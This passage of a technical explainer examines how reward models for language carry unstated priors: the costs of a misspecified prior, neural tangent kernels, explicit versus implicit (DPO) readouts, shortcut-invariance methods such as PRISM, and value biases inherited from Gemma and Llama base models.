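Just above a length scale of 1.33, behaviour 3 becomes the better choice, but only by a tiny margin, so a system that kept choosing behaviour 1 would lose almost nothing. The loss from choosing the wrong behaviour grows further from this threshold. If length scale 3 is right, choosing behaviour 1 loses 1.30 on average, whereas if length scale 1 is right, choosing behaviour 3 loses only 0.34. A developer who cannot decide between these two length scales might reasonably pick behaviour 3, because the possible loss is smaller.

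Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give a general bound on such losses. Their learner makes H decisions in a row and sees a reward after each one. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws one possible set of average rewards from the posterior and takes the action that is best under that draw. If the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most B, using the wrong prior costs at most

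2H² · TV · B

in total. TV is the total variation distance between the true prior and the one used, meaning the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any event. With ten decisions, B = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 10. The bound holds for any pair of priors and any number of actions, and Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of this limit, so the factor H² is unavoidable in general.

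The bound also depends on how the learner uses its posterior. If the learner takes the action with the highest value across k draws instead of one, the bound and the worst-case loss both grow by a factor of k. Some rules have no useful bound of this kind. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a learner that always takes a particular action if the prior gives that action any chance of being the best. An arbitrarily small change to the prior can change whether this learner takes the action.

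One step in their proof also shows that contaminating a prior has a smaller effect on average than the wide ranges suggest. For two priors with the same likelihood, the distance between the posteriors is at most twice the distance between the priors, averaged over data generated by one of the two priors. Replacing a tenth of a prior therefore changes the probability of a statement by at most 0.2 on average, whereas the range from 0.16 to 0.84 was 0.69 wide. That range is wider because it uses a contamination designed for one particular set of comparisons, and a contamination chosen in advance would rarely match the comparisons so well.

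The bound is less useful when the priors are different kernels. For the two score differences r(1) − r(0) and r(3) − r(1), the squared-exponential priors with length scales 1 and 3 are about 0.33 apart. With two decisions, the bound is about 2.6B, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 2B. Kernels that seem equally reasonable can therefore be too far apart for the bound to usefully limit the loss from using one in place of the other.

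An experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues suggests that getting the covariances wrong substantially reduces performance in practice. The learner faced many short tasks, each with six actions and ten decisions. The actions formed two groups of three, with strongly correlated rewards within each group. One version of the learner used earlier tasks to learn only the average reward of each action, and assumed the actions were independent. Another also learned the correlations. After exploring 5,000 tasks, the second version did about as well as a learner that knew the true prior, while the first levelled off well below that level. In a reward model, the kernel supplies these correlations.

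The learner in this theory sees a real reward after every decision, so most of the loss from a wrong prior comes early. A policy trained against a fixed reward model gets no such correction. If the prior wrongly favours behaviour 1 and nobody collects a comparison involving behaviour 3, the policy loses the same 1.30 on average every time the choice arises.

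## Architecture as a prior

The architecture of a neural reward model, meaning the arrangement of its layers and the way it computes its final score, does much of what a kernel would do. It influences which unseen answers gain or lose score when the model is trained to fit a comparison.

### The gradient kernel

Let θ be the network's weights, and ∇r(x) the list of rates at which the score of x changes as each weight changes. One training step on one comparison moves the weights in the direction ∇r(winner) − ∇r(loser). To first order, the score of any other behaviour x then changes by

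Δr(x) ≈ η g [Θ(x, winner) − Θ(x, loser)]

Θ(x, x′) = ∇r(x) · ∇r(x′)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. The formula has the same form as the one for the mean of a Gaussian process. The score of an uncompared behaviour rises if that behaviour is closer to the winner than to the loser.

The two walker models show how this works with a single weight. Suppose a walker moving at 1 metre per second beats one that stands still. Because the gradient depends on the model's feature, a training step on this comparison raises r(2) − r(1) by ηg if the feature is speed, and lowers it by ηg if the feature is closeness to a target speed of 1.

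The kernel is much harder to write down for a large network. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three reasons: the kernel is a sum over every parameter, it changes as training changes the parameters, and it depends on the random starting weights. The sum includes only the parameters that training may change, so a developer who freezes some layers to save memory also changes the kernel, and therefore how preferences spread to unseen answers.

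### Very wide networks and fine-tuned ones

All three difficulties disappear in one idealised case. Neal showed in 1996 that the output of a randomly initialised network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide, and Lee and colleagues extended this to any depth in 2017. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) states that Neal's result also requires the weights to be independent draws from the same distribution. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that in the same limit the gradient kernel of the untrained network converges to a fixed function, which depends on choices such as the depth and the nonlinearity, so choosing an architecture there amounts to choosing a kernel.

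The infinite-width limit involves two kernels. One is the covariance of the random network's outputs, which gives the posterior if we apply Bayes' rule to the network. The other is the gradient kernel, which describes training by gradient descent. *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning* (2022) treats them separately to distinguish the effect of the model from that of the inference algorithm. So even in this limit, the architecture alone does not determine the prior.

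A reward model for language meets neither of Neal's conditions. Its width is finite, and its weights come from pretraining, so they are far from independent random draws. What may survive is a weaker claim, that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the score stays close to its linear approximation:

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + ∇r(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting point. If training also penalises the squared distance from θ₀ with strength λ/2, the result is the most probable function under a Gaussian process with mean r(x; θ₀) and kernel Θ/λ. The prior that nobody wrote down then has an explicit form.

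Whether real fine-tuning stays this close to linear depends on the set-up. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often matched the kernel approximation when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. Reward models usually add a new layer that outputs a number instead, so the result may not apply to them.

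In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning does not always behave linearly, and propose enforcing linearity with the penalty on distance from θ₀. They prove that the penalty bounds how far the weights can move, however long training lasts. But their general bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation still grows with training time. That bound also assumes a squared-error loss and covers only the outputs on the training examples, so it gives no guarantee about behaviour outside the queried region, where the kernel matters most.

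*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear, but also notes that fully nonlinear networks can provably learn some functions from fewer examples than any kernel method, because they learn which features are relevant. When a reward model learns features this way, the comparisons change the kernel, and a fixed kernel no longer describes the prior. The gradient kernel is therefore a good guide to how an architecture spreads preferences, but it is unlikely to give exact numbers for a real reward model.

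### Explicit and implicit reward models

The best test of architecture as a prior would change one part of a reward model and keep everything else the same. Language models make this possible, because there are two common ways to read a score out of them:

explicit: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

implicit: r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The explicit model is the usual kind, in which a linear layer with weights u turns the network's hidden representation h(x, y) into a score. The implicit model has no extra layer. Its score is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before training. Solving the expression for the optimal policy under a KL penalty for the reward r gives this score plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which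 Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model using this score, so it also produces an implicit reward model.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference data set at a time and tested on held-out pairs from that set and on five other sets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, close to a tie. On the other data sets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit models lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most.

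The weakness also affected the policies trained with these scores. Lin and colleagues trained the same DPO-trained model for two more rounds on answers ranked by either the explicit or the implicit reward model. The share of answers that beat GPT-4's on a standard benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. However, the two reward models were trained with different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data, so they differed in more than the readout.

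### Hidden representations against tokens

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain the gap by working out what one training step does to the score of an unseen answer. They simplify by keeping the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only the last layer. For the explicit model, the gradient is then just h, and the score of an unseen answer y changes by

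Δr(y) = η g h(y) · [h(winner) − h(loser)]

The reward depends on the words in y only through the representation of y. Pretrained representations tend to encode meaning, so a preference can carry over to an answer that shares no words with the training data.

For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the unseen answer and one from a compared answer. Each pair contributes the inner product of the representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient

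ρ = 1[same token] − p − q + s

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two terms are the probabilities of each token in the other's context. s is the inner product of the two next-token distributions. Pairs with the winner count positively and pairs with the loser count negatively.

Suppose the winning answer contains "yes" where the unseen answer contains "certainly", each word has a probability of 0.3 in the other's context, and s = 0.2. Then ρ is −0.4, whereas it would be 0.6 if both answers contained "yes". If the contexts have similar representations, rewarding "yes" lowers the score of "certainly" because the two words are interchangeable there.

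Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem for single-token answers. The theorem assumes that both kinds of model can fit the comparisons perfectly, the representations stay fixed, and the learning rate is small enough. Under these conditions, the implicit model is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of tokens that were absent from training, however long training lasts and however good the representations are. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every such pair that the maximum-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest weight vector that scores each winner at least one point above its loser.

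In a small example, the prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and annotators prefer "yes" to "no". The starting probabilities are 0.3 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". One training step on the implicit model changes the score of "yes" by +0.9 and that of "no" by −1.1, in units of ηgβ²|h|². The scores of "sure" and "never" both change by −0.1, so they remain tied, because each token has its own weights in the last layer and no comparison changes the weights for "sure" or "never".

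Suppose the explicit model represents "yes" as (1, 0), "no" as (−1, 0), "sure" as (0.9, 0.4) and "never" as (−0.9, 0.4). The difference between "sure" and "never" is 0.9 times the difference between "yes" and "no", so by the span condition the comparisons determine how much better "sure" is than "never". The same comparison does not determine this under the implicit model's formula, so the queried region itself depends on the readout. The implicit model scores "sure" and "never" equally because it starts with π equal to π_ref, where every answer scores zero.

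Real answers have many tokens, and training usually changes the representations too, so Razin and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they trained all the weights of four small language models. The prompts were questions about whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers always expressed agreement in one of four fixed wordings, such as "A truthful reply is yes". Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these wordings perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. This is so far below chance that training must have taught them the reverse preference, as the negative coefficients predict.

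### Results on ordinary preference data

Razin and colleagues ran their main experiment on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each, which gave 18 matched pairs of reward models. Within a pair, the starting model, data, loss and training schedule were the same. The training data were 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a set of general chat answers ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people. The tests used held-out answers, versions of them that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish, and maths and code problems from other benchmarks. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 training comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

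| Test set | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: implicit | Trained on maths: explicit | Trained on maths: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
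| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit model on paraphrased answers in all 18 pairs, and on translated answers in most comparisons. The implicit model was more accurate in 78% of the pairs on RewardBench maths and 72% on code. The two kinds did equally well on RewardMATH.

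In this experiment, the clearest evidence that the architecture acts as a prior comes from the models trained on maths. Both kinds of model fit the training data almost perfectly, and their accuracy on held-out problems from the same source differs by only 0.1 points, so a developer who compared them on such problems would have no reason to prefer either. Yet on maths problems from RewardBench, one is right 98.8% of the time and the other is close to guessing. On code, the implicit model leads by almost 14 points.

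Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording. The chat results support this less directly than the controlled experiment does. Paraphrasing lowers the scores of both kinds of model by about the same amount (6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones), and translation into French lowers the explicit models' scores more (10.7 points, compared with 3.0). The implicit models do worse on the altered answers mainly because they already did worse on the originals. Razin and colleagues respond that the held-out chat answers differ from the training answers in wording, though they have a similar structure, so they also test robustness to wording. This is plausible, but it means the size of the drop is a poor measure of the effect.

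Each readout does better in some settings. On RewardBench maths, the implicit model scores 22 points higher than the explicit model after training on chat, but 47 points lower after training on maths. Razin and colleagues' theory explains why the explicit model should lose its advantage when the subject changes, but not why the implicit model should sometimes win, which they leave as an open question.

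Results from a later benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, fit the general pattern. An implicit model with 8 billion parameters averages 55 points, while four explicit models of similar size average 62 to 70. The models also differ in training data, so the readout may account for only a small part of the gap.

### Other explanations for the gap

Before this work, a common explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task. Its score for an answer rises only if the language model becomes more likely to write that answer. It therefore seems to need to generate good answers as well as recognise them, and for many problems finding a solution is much harder than checking one.

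Razin and colleagues prove that this explanation is flawed. An implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that factor is 148. If the starting model generates a correct answer once in a trillion tries, the trained model may still need billions of tries, even though it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

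The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it, so the researchers also tested the claim. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. After training on 1,000 graphs with ten points each, the implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The implicit model never produced a valid route itself when given one attempt per graph.

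They also ruled out two smaller differences. The implicit score uses the representations at every token and subtracts the starting model's log-probability, while the explicit score uses only the last token's representation. Averaging over all tokens in the explicit model, or removing the subtraction from the implicit one, left the pattern unchanged in tests with one 8-billion-parameter model. A third readout prompts the language model to judge whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Although this readout also relies on a token probability, it behaved much like the explicit model, with 66.7% on paraphrased chat answers and 49.7% on RewardBench maths after training on chat. The pattern seems to depend on whether the score uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

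Developers also use the implicit readout to score unfinished answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes models that learn from labels for whether a complete solution is correct, and then score each partial solution by its log-ratio. The labels constrain only the total for the whole solution. Many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the labels equally well, so the division has to come from the architecture and the starting model.

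### Loss and regularisation

The training objective can also carry assumptions that the comparisons do not test, the simplest of which concern the scale of the scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies graded judgements, where a model learns both the scores and the thresholds between grades. Without regularisation, scores and thresholds can grow together and make the loss arbitrarily low, and in the paper's experiments the scores kept growing. A penalty on the thresholds kept them bounded. Such a penalty may leave the ranking of answers unchanged, but the scale still matters in reinforcement learning.

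Another kind of penalty directly concerns behaviour that nobody compared. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes adding this term to the loss:

average of r over sampled unfamiliar behaviour − average of r over the data set

Minimising the penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar behaviour, while its second part stops the model from giving everything a very low score. This is close to an explicit prior that unfamiliar behaviour is worse than familiar behaviour, whereas a Gaussian process with mean zero gives unfamiliar behaviour an average score. The penalty is a cautious choice, but it would also lower the score of a new kind of answer that people would love, and its effect depends on which unfamiliar behaviour the developer samples. The paper borrows the idea from work on learning from fixed data sets and does not use it in its own experiments.

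### Designed invariances

Some researchers change the prior on purpose by naming features that should not affect the score. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) calls such features shortcuts. The best-known example is answer length. If the answers annotators prefer are usually longer, a reward model may learn to favour length itself.

The theory behind the PRISM method starts from an invariant kernel, which averages an ordinary kernel k over all transformed versions of both answers. The transformations might make an answer longer or change its tone. Under this kernel, an answer and its longer version always have the same score. The folded kernel for the walkers had this kind of invariance, which comparisons among slow walkers could not test.

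What PRISM actually trains is looser than this theory. It measures a list of shortcut features for each answer and minimises

−log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser) − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features. In that case the shortcuts cannot explain the choice, and the loss pushes the two scores slightly further apart. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut feature within a batch of answers. The first change is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair whose scores differ by 1, it strengthens the training signal by at most about 7%. The correlation penalty may therefore account for most of the method's effect.

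Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on a mixture of eight preference data sets. On RewardBench, it scored 87.8, against 84.7 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 87.0 for the best rival method. (They also list the Bradley–Terry average as 83.6, but the category scores are the same in both listings and average 84.7.) On RM-Bench, a harder test with subtle differences in style and content, PRISM averaged 71.0, against 70.1 for the runner-up. On the hardest third of that benchmark, it scored 46.9, behind five of the twelve other models. The paper gives no error bars, so the leads of less than a point are weak evidence.

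PRISM's effect on the shortcuts themselves is clearer. On RM-Bench, the ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length and to some extent with tone and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing excessively). PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero. The method did what its developers intended, but whether they chose the right goal remains an open question.

Comparisons cannot fully answer that question. If longer answers in the data are also more thorough, the data do not show which quality people wanted, as with thoroughness and politeness. Declaring length a shortcut is like giving its weight a prior variance of zero. The model then attributes the whole preference to thoroughness, and its prediction for a short, thorough answer against a long, shallow one becomes certain, although nobody has compared such a pair.

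Most people would accept this assumption for sycophancy. It is less clearly right for length, since a request for a detailed explanation may deserve a long answer, and a correlation of zero across a batch would then be a mistake. The list in Ye and colleagues' experiments also includes creativity and helpfulness, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10. For helpfulness, the researchers prompted it to rate how helpful and informative the answer was. Penalizing the correlation between this rating and the reward discourages the model from giving higher rewards for a quality that most annotators were presumably trying to reward.

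Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance. Features that nobody lists keep whatever influence the data and the architecture give them. A developer could test a listed feature by collecting comparisons in which only that feature varies, such as a concise answer against a padded version with the same content. Those comparisons would bring the feature's effect into the queried region, at least for answers of that kind, so the developer would no longer have to assume it is zero.

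## Pretraining as a prior

A reward model for language starts from a base model, a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. When fine-tuning stays close to linear, the base model supplies the prior mean, r(x; θ₀). For a linear reward model, we can calculate exactly how much of that starting point remains after training.

### What gradient descent leaves unchanged

Suppose a linear reward model, r(x) = θ · φ(x), starts training with the weights θ₀. For comparison m, let dₘ = φ(winnerₘ) − φ(loserₘ). One step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss replaces θ with

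θ + η Σ gₘ dₘ

where η is the learning rate and gₘ is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. Each step adds a weighted sum of the compared differences. However long training lasts, the weights therefore have the form

θ = θ₀ + Σ αₘ dₘ

Now take two new behaviours, a and b. Split φ(a) − φ(b) into a part s that lies in the span of the compared differences and a part u at right angles to all of them. Because u · dₘ = 0 for every m,

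r(a) − r(b) = θ · s + θ₀ · u

Training on the comparisons changes the first term but leaves the second at its initial value. If u = 0, the pair meets the span condition, and with enough data and training the starting weights stop mattering.

In the example with thoroughness and politeness, every compared pair differed by a multiple of (1, 1), and the comparisons fixed the sum of the two weights at 2. Gradient descent then moves the weights along (1, 1) until their sum is 2.

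| Starting weights | Final weights | Probability of preferring the more thorough, less polite answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 50% |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 73% |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 27% |

All three models predict 88% for a difference of (1, 1). In each case, training ends at the point closest to θ₀ that fits the comparisons. Bayes' rule gives the same prediction under a normal prior centred on θ₀ with equal variance in every direction, so the starting weights act as a prior mean. Razin and colleagues' theorem about unseen tokens relies on the same fact.

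Even inside the span, the influence of the starting weights can last a long time. Near the best fit, gradient descent removes the remaining error in each direction at a rate proportional to the squared spread of the compared differences in that direction. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in one direction, it has removed less than 5% in a direction with a tenth of the spread.

Practical training differs from plain gradient descent. It often uses weight decay, which slowly shrinks all the weights towards zero, including the component that the comparisons don't affect. It also often uses the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately. If the only compared difference is (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, but AdamW's first step moves both by about the same amount, which takes the weights outside the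 span of that difference. The score of an uncompared behaviour then changes because of the optimiser rather than a human judgement.

### When the features change too

The derivation assumes fixed features and needs care when applied to a language model. The layer that produces the score is usually new, so its starting weights carry no preferences from pretraining. Pretraining supplies the representation that this layer reads, but developers usually train that representation too.

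*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) analyses the simplest such case, in which a matrix B turns the input into features and a vector v turns the features into an output. A reward model of this form would be r(x) = v · Bx. The paper shows that fine-tuning never changes Bu if the input direction u is orthogonal to the training data. The proof uses squared error, but the same argument works for the Bradley–Terry loss if the training inputs are replaced by the differences between compared inputs. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the features for u as they were after pretraining, but changes the vector v that turns them into a reward.

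Suppose the input lists thoroughness and politeness, and pretraining has produced a single feature that is their sum, B = (1, 1), with weight v in the reward. The compared answers differ only in thoroughness, by one unit, and people choose the more thorough answer 88% of the time, so a unit of thoroughness should be worth 2 points. If training changes only v, starting from 0, then v ends at 2 and a unit of politeness is also worth 2. If training also changes B, in very small steps, v ends at 1.25 and the thoroughness entry of B at 1.60, so a unit of thoroughness is still worth 2. The politeness entry stays at 1, which makes a unit of politeness worth 1.25. Although none of the compared answers differed in politeness, the model predicts that people will choose an answer that is one unit more polite 88% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second.

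Kumar and colleagues call this effect feature distortion. They prove that when the pretrained features are good, training the whole network does worse on inputs far from the training data than training only the last layer, even if training stops early. On ten image-classification data sets, training the whole network instead of only the last layer raised accuracy on familiar kinds of images from 83% to 85%, but lowered it on unfamiliar kinds from 66% to 59%. Training the last layer first and then the whole network avoided this drop. With lower-quality pretrained features, training the whole network could be the better choice even for unfamiliar images.

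These results are about images, and no theorem establishes how large the distortion is in a reward model for language. They do suggest that fine-tuning such a model changes the scores of answers that were never compared, in ways that depend on how the base model represented those answers.

### "Love" and "freedom"

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models from different base models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

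The statistical evidence in that study was weak. Reward models ranked tokens more similarly when they shared a base model, but also when they had similar ranks on the RewardBench leaderboard. In a regression that included both factors, leaderboard rank explained most of the similarity, and the effect of the base model (p < .10) fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up with more prompts and a fixed set of words from psychology word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, scored 263 of these words as answers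 to 54 prompts, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues (2026) call a medium effect. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot.

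Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion words over agency words, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens from the full vocabulary, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second test used 2,040 words for five moral concerns. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. For example, Gemma-based models ranked loyalty words higher both as the best thing in the world and as the worst. That looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than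 a difference in values, so the result for agency and communion is more convincing.

The 54 prompts also vary little, since they are rewordings of two questions, with changes such as "greatest" to "best" and "ever" to "of all time". The study therefore shows that the difference persists when the questions are reworded, but provides little evidence about other questions.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

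If the reward models inherited this difference, the base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues (2026) checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been through pretraining showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts.

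They then treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Nothing in the formula for the implicit reward, β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], requires π to be a trained version of π_ref. With Llama as π and Gemma as π_ref, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever write, since a tiny probability can still be thousands of times larger than another. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

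½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

Here p and q are the probabilities of a token under the first and second model. In a test on a copy of Gemma trained to answer with ten words about authority, the measure recovered all ten.

On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token in the step from Gemma 2B to Llama 3B, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting token. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, and the gap mostly grew with model size. A base model's tendencies depend partly on the random seed of its pretraining, but the seed is unlikely to explain a difference that appears at every size.

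### Training with identical data

Open reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues (2026) also trained their own in pairs. One model in each pair started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the other from Gemma 2 2B Instruct, with the same comparisons, loss and training settings. They trained on either about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork or subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 from the larger Unified Feedback collection. After every 1,000 training steps, they scored the whole vocabulary on the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

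In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The rankings of agency and communion words then settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. As expected, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

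This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the base model is the only thing the researchers deliberately changed. It also fits the linear derivation. If part of the difference between an agency word and a communion word lies in the span of the compared differences, training should remove the disagreement in that part and leave it in the rest.

This is only an analogy, though. The researchers used AdamW and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, so the starting component may not stay exactly fixed. A plateau could also occur because training was too short to change directions in which the comparisons vary little, or because the learning rate fell as training went on.

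### Whether more data removes the difference

The experiments partly support the objection that these reward models were trained on too few comparisons. In the runs on Unified Feedback, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and Christian and colleagues (2026) estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 pairs or more. Some preference data sets are several times larger than that.

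The threshold of 100,000 comparisons may not hold generally, since it comes from two base models and two kinds of value. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened, and it persisted after training on 106,000 comparisons.

A large difference also remained between two reward models from another group, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, after training on a larger number of comparisons (more than 630,000). However, their training included a regulariser that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences. Christian and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this and say the effect of the regulariser needs its own experiment.

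The experiment increased the amount of training along with the amount of data. Each run made two passes over its comparisons, so the run with 106,000 pairs had about eight times as many updates as the run with 13,000. The experiment therefore cannot show whether new comparisons or more updates closed the gap. The Skywork run suggests that updates alone are not enough, since most of its training took place after the rankings had settled.

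The content of the comparisons probably matters more than their number, as it does in the linear model. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. Preference training on widely used data sets hardly changed the values that models expressed, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed similar values. Synthetic data with a wider gap in values between the two answers could override the models' earlier tendencies.

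Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the content of the data more directly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and trained language models on mixtures ranging from all one group's answers to all the other's. DPO on a balanced mixture left a model close to its starting preference. Bringing a strongly partisan model back to neutral with DPO required a clear majority of the opposing group's answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, could do this with a roughly balanced mixture.

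The formula for the implicit reward explains why DPO behaves this way. If people choose each of two answers half the time, the best fit gives both the same score, and equal scores leave their relative probabilities as they were in the starting model. Suppose that model gives one answer 99 times the probability of the other. For DPO to make them equally likely, 61% of comparisons must favour the less likely answer if β = 0.1, and 91% if β = 0.5. An explicit reward model's scores for pairs that people compared are not tied to its base model in this way, so it can give two answers equal scores even if the base model made one much more likely.

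But a policy trained against an explicit reward model does have that anchor, because the KL penalty ties it to its starting model. The base model can therefore influence the result twice, through the starting policy and through the reward model. Suppose the starting policy is four times as likely to output "love" as "freedom". If the reward model scores the words equally, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the reward model comes from the same base and scores "love" one point higher, the optimal policy with β = 0.5 gives odds of about 30 to 1.

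Liu and colleagues found that models also moved towards the opinions in the training mixture on questions the data did not cover, but less than on covered questions. This shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers. The starting preferences came from earlier fine-tuning, not pretraining, so the study shows how long a starting preference can last but not how strong pretrained preferences are.

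### Evidence from trained policies

A separate group, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), found a similar pattern in the behaviour of language models in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They gave the models short scenarios in which someone has to comment on a friend's creation, such as a cake, which the speaker privately rates at one to five stars. The models chose from eight phrases, including "amazing" and "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a cognitive model that explains such choices by how much weight the speaker puts on being informative, being kind, and appearing to care about both.

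One study trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference data sets, using either DPO or reinforcement learning, which gave eight combinations. The models shifted most in the first quarter of training. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, whichever data set and method were used. Both models became more informative with UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, than with a data set that emphasises harmlessness. But the feedback shifted each model differently and did not make the two converge.

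One exception was the balance between the informativeness and the kindness that the speaker wants to project. Under reinforcement learning, all four combinations of model and data moved to a similar balance. This may be because they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both data sets. ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues (2026) tested, is based on Llama, so a Qwen policy trained against it receives its rewards from a model with a different base.

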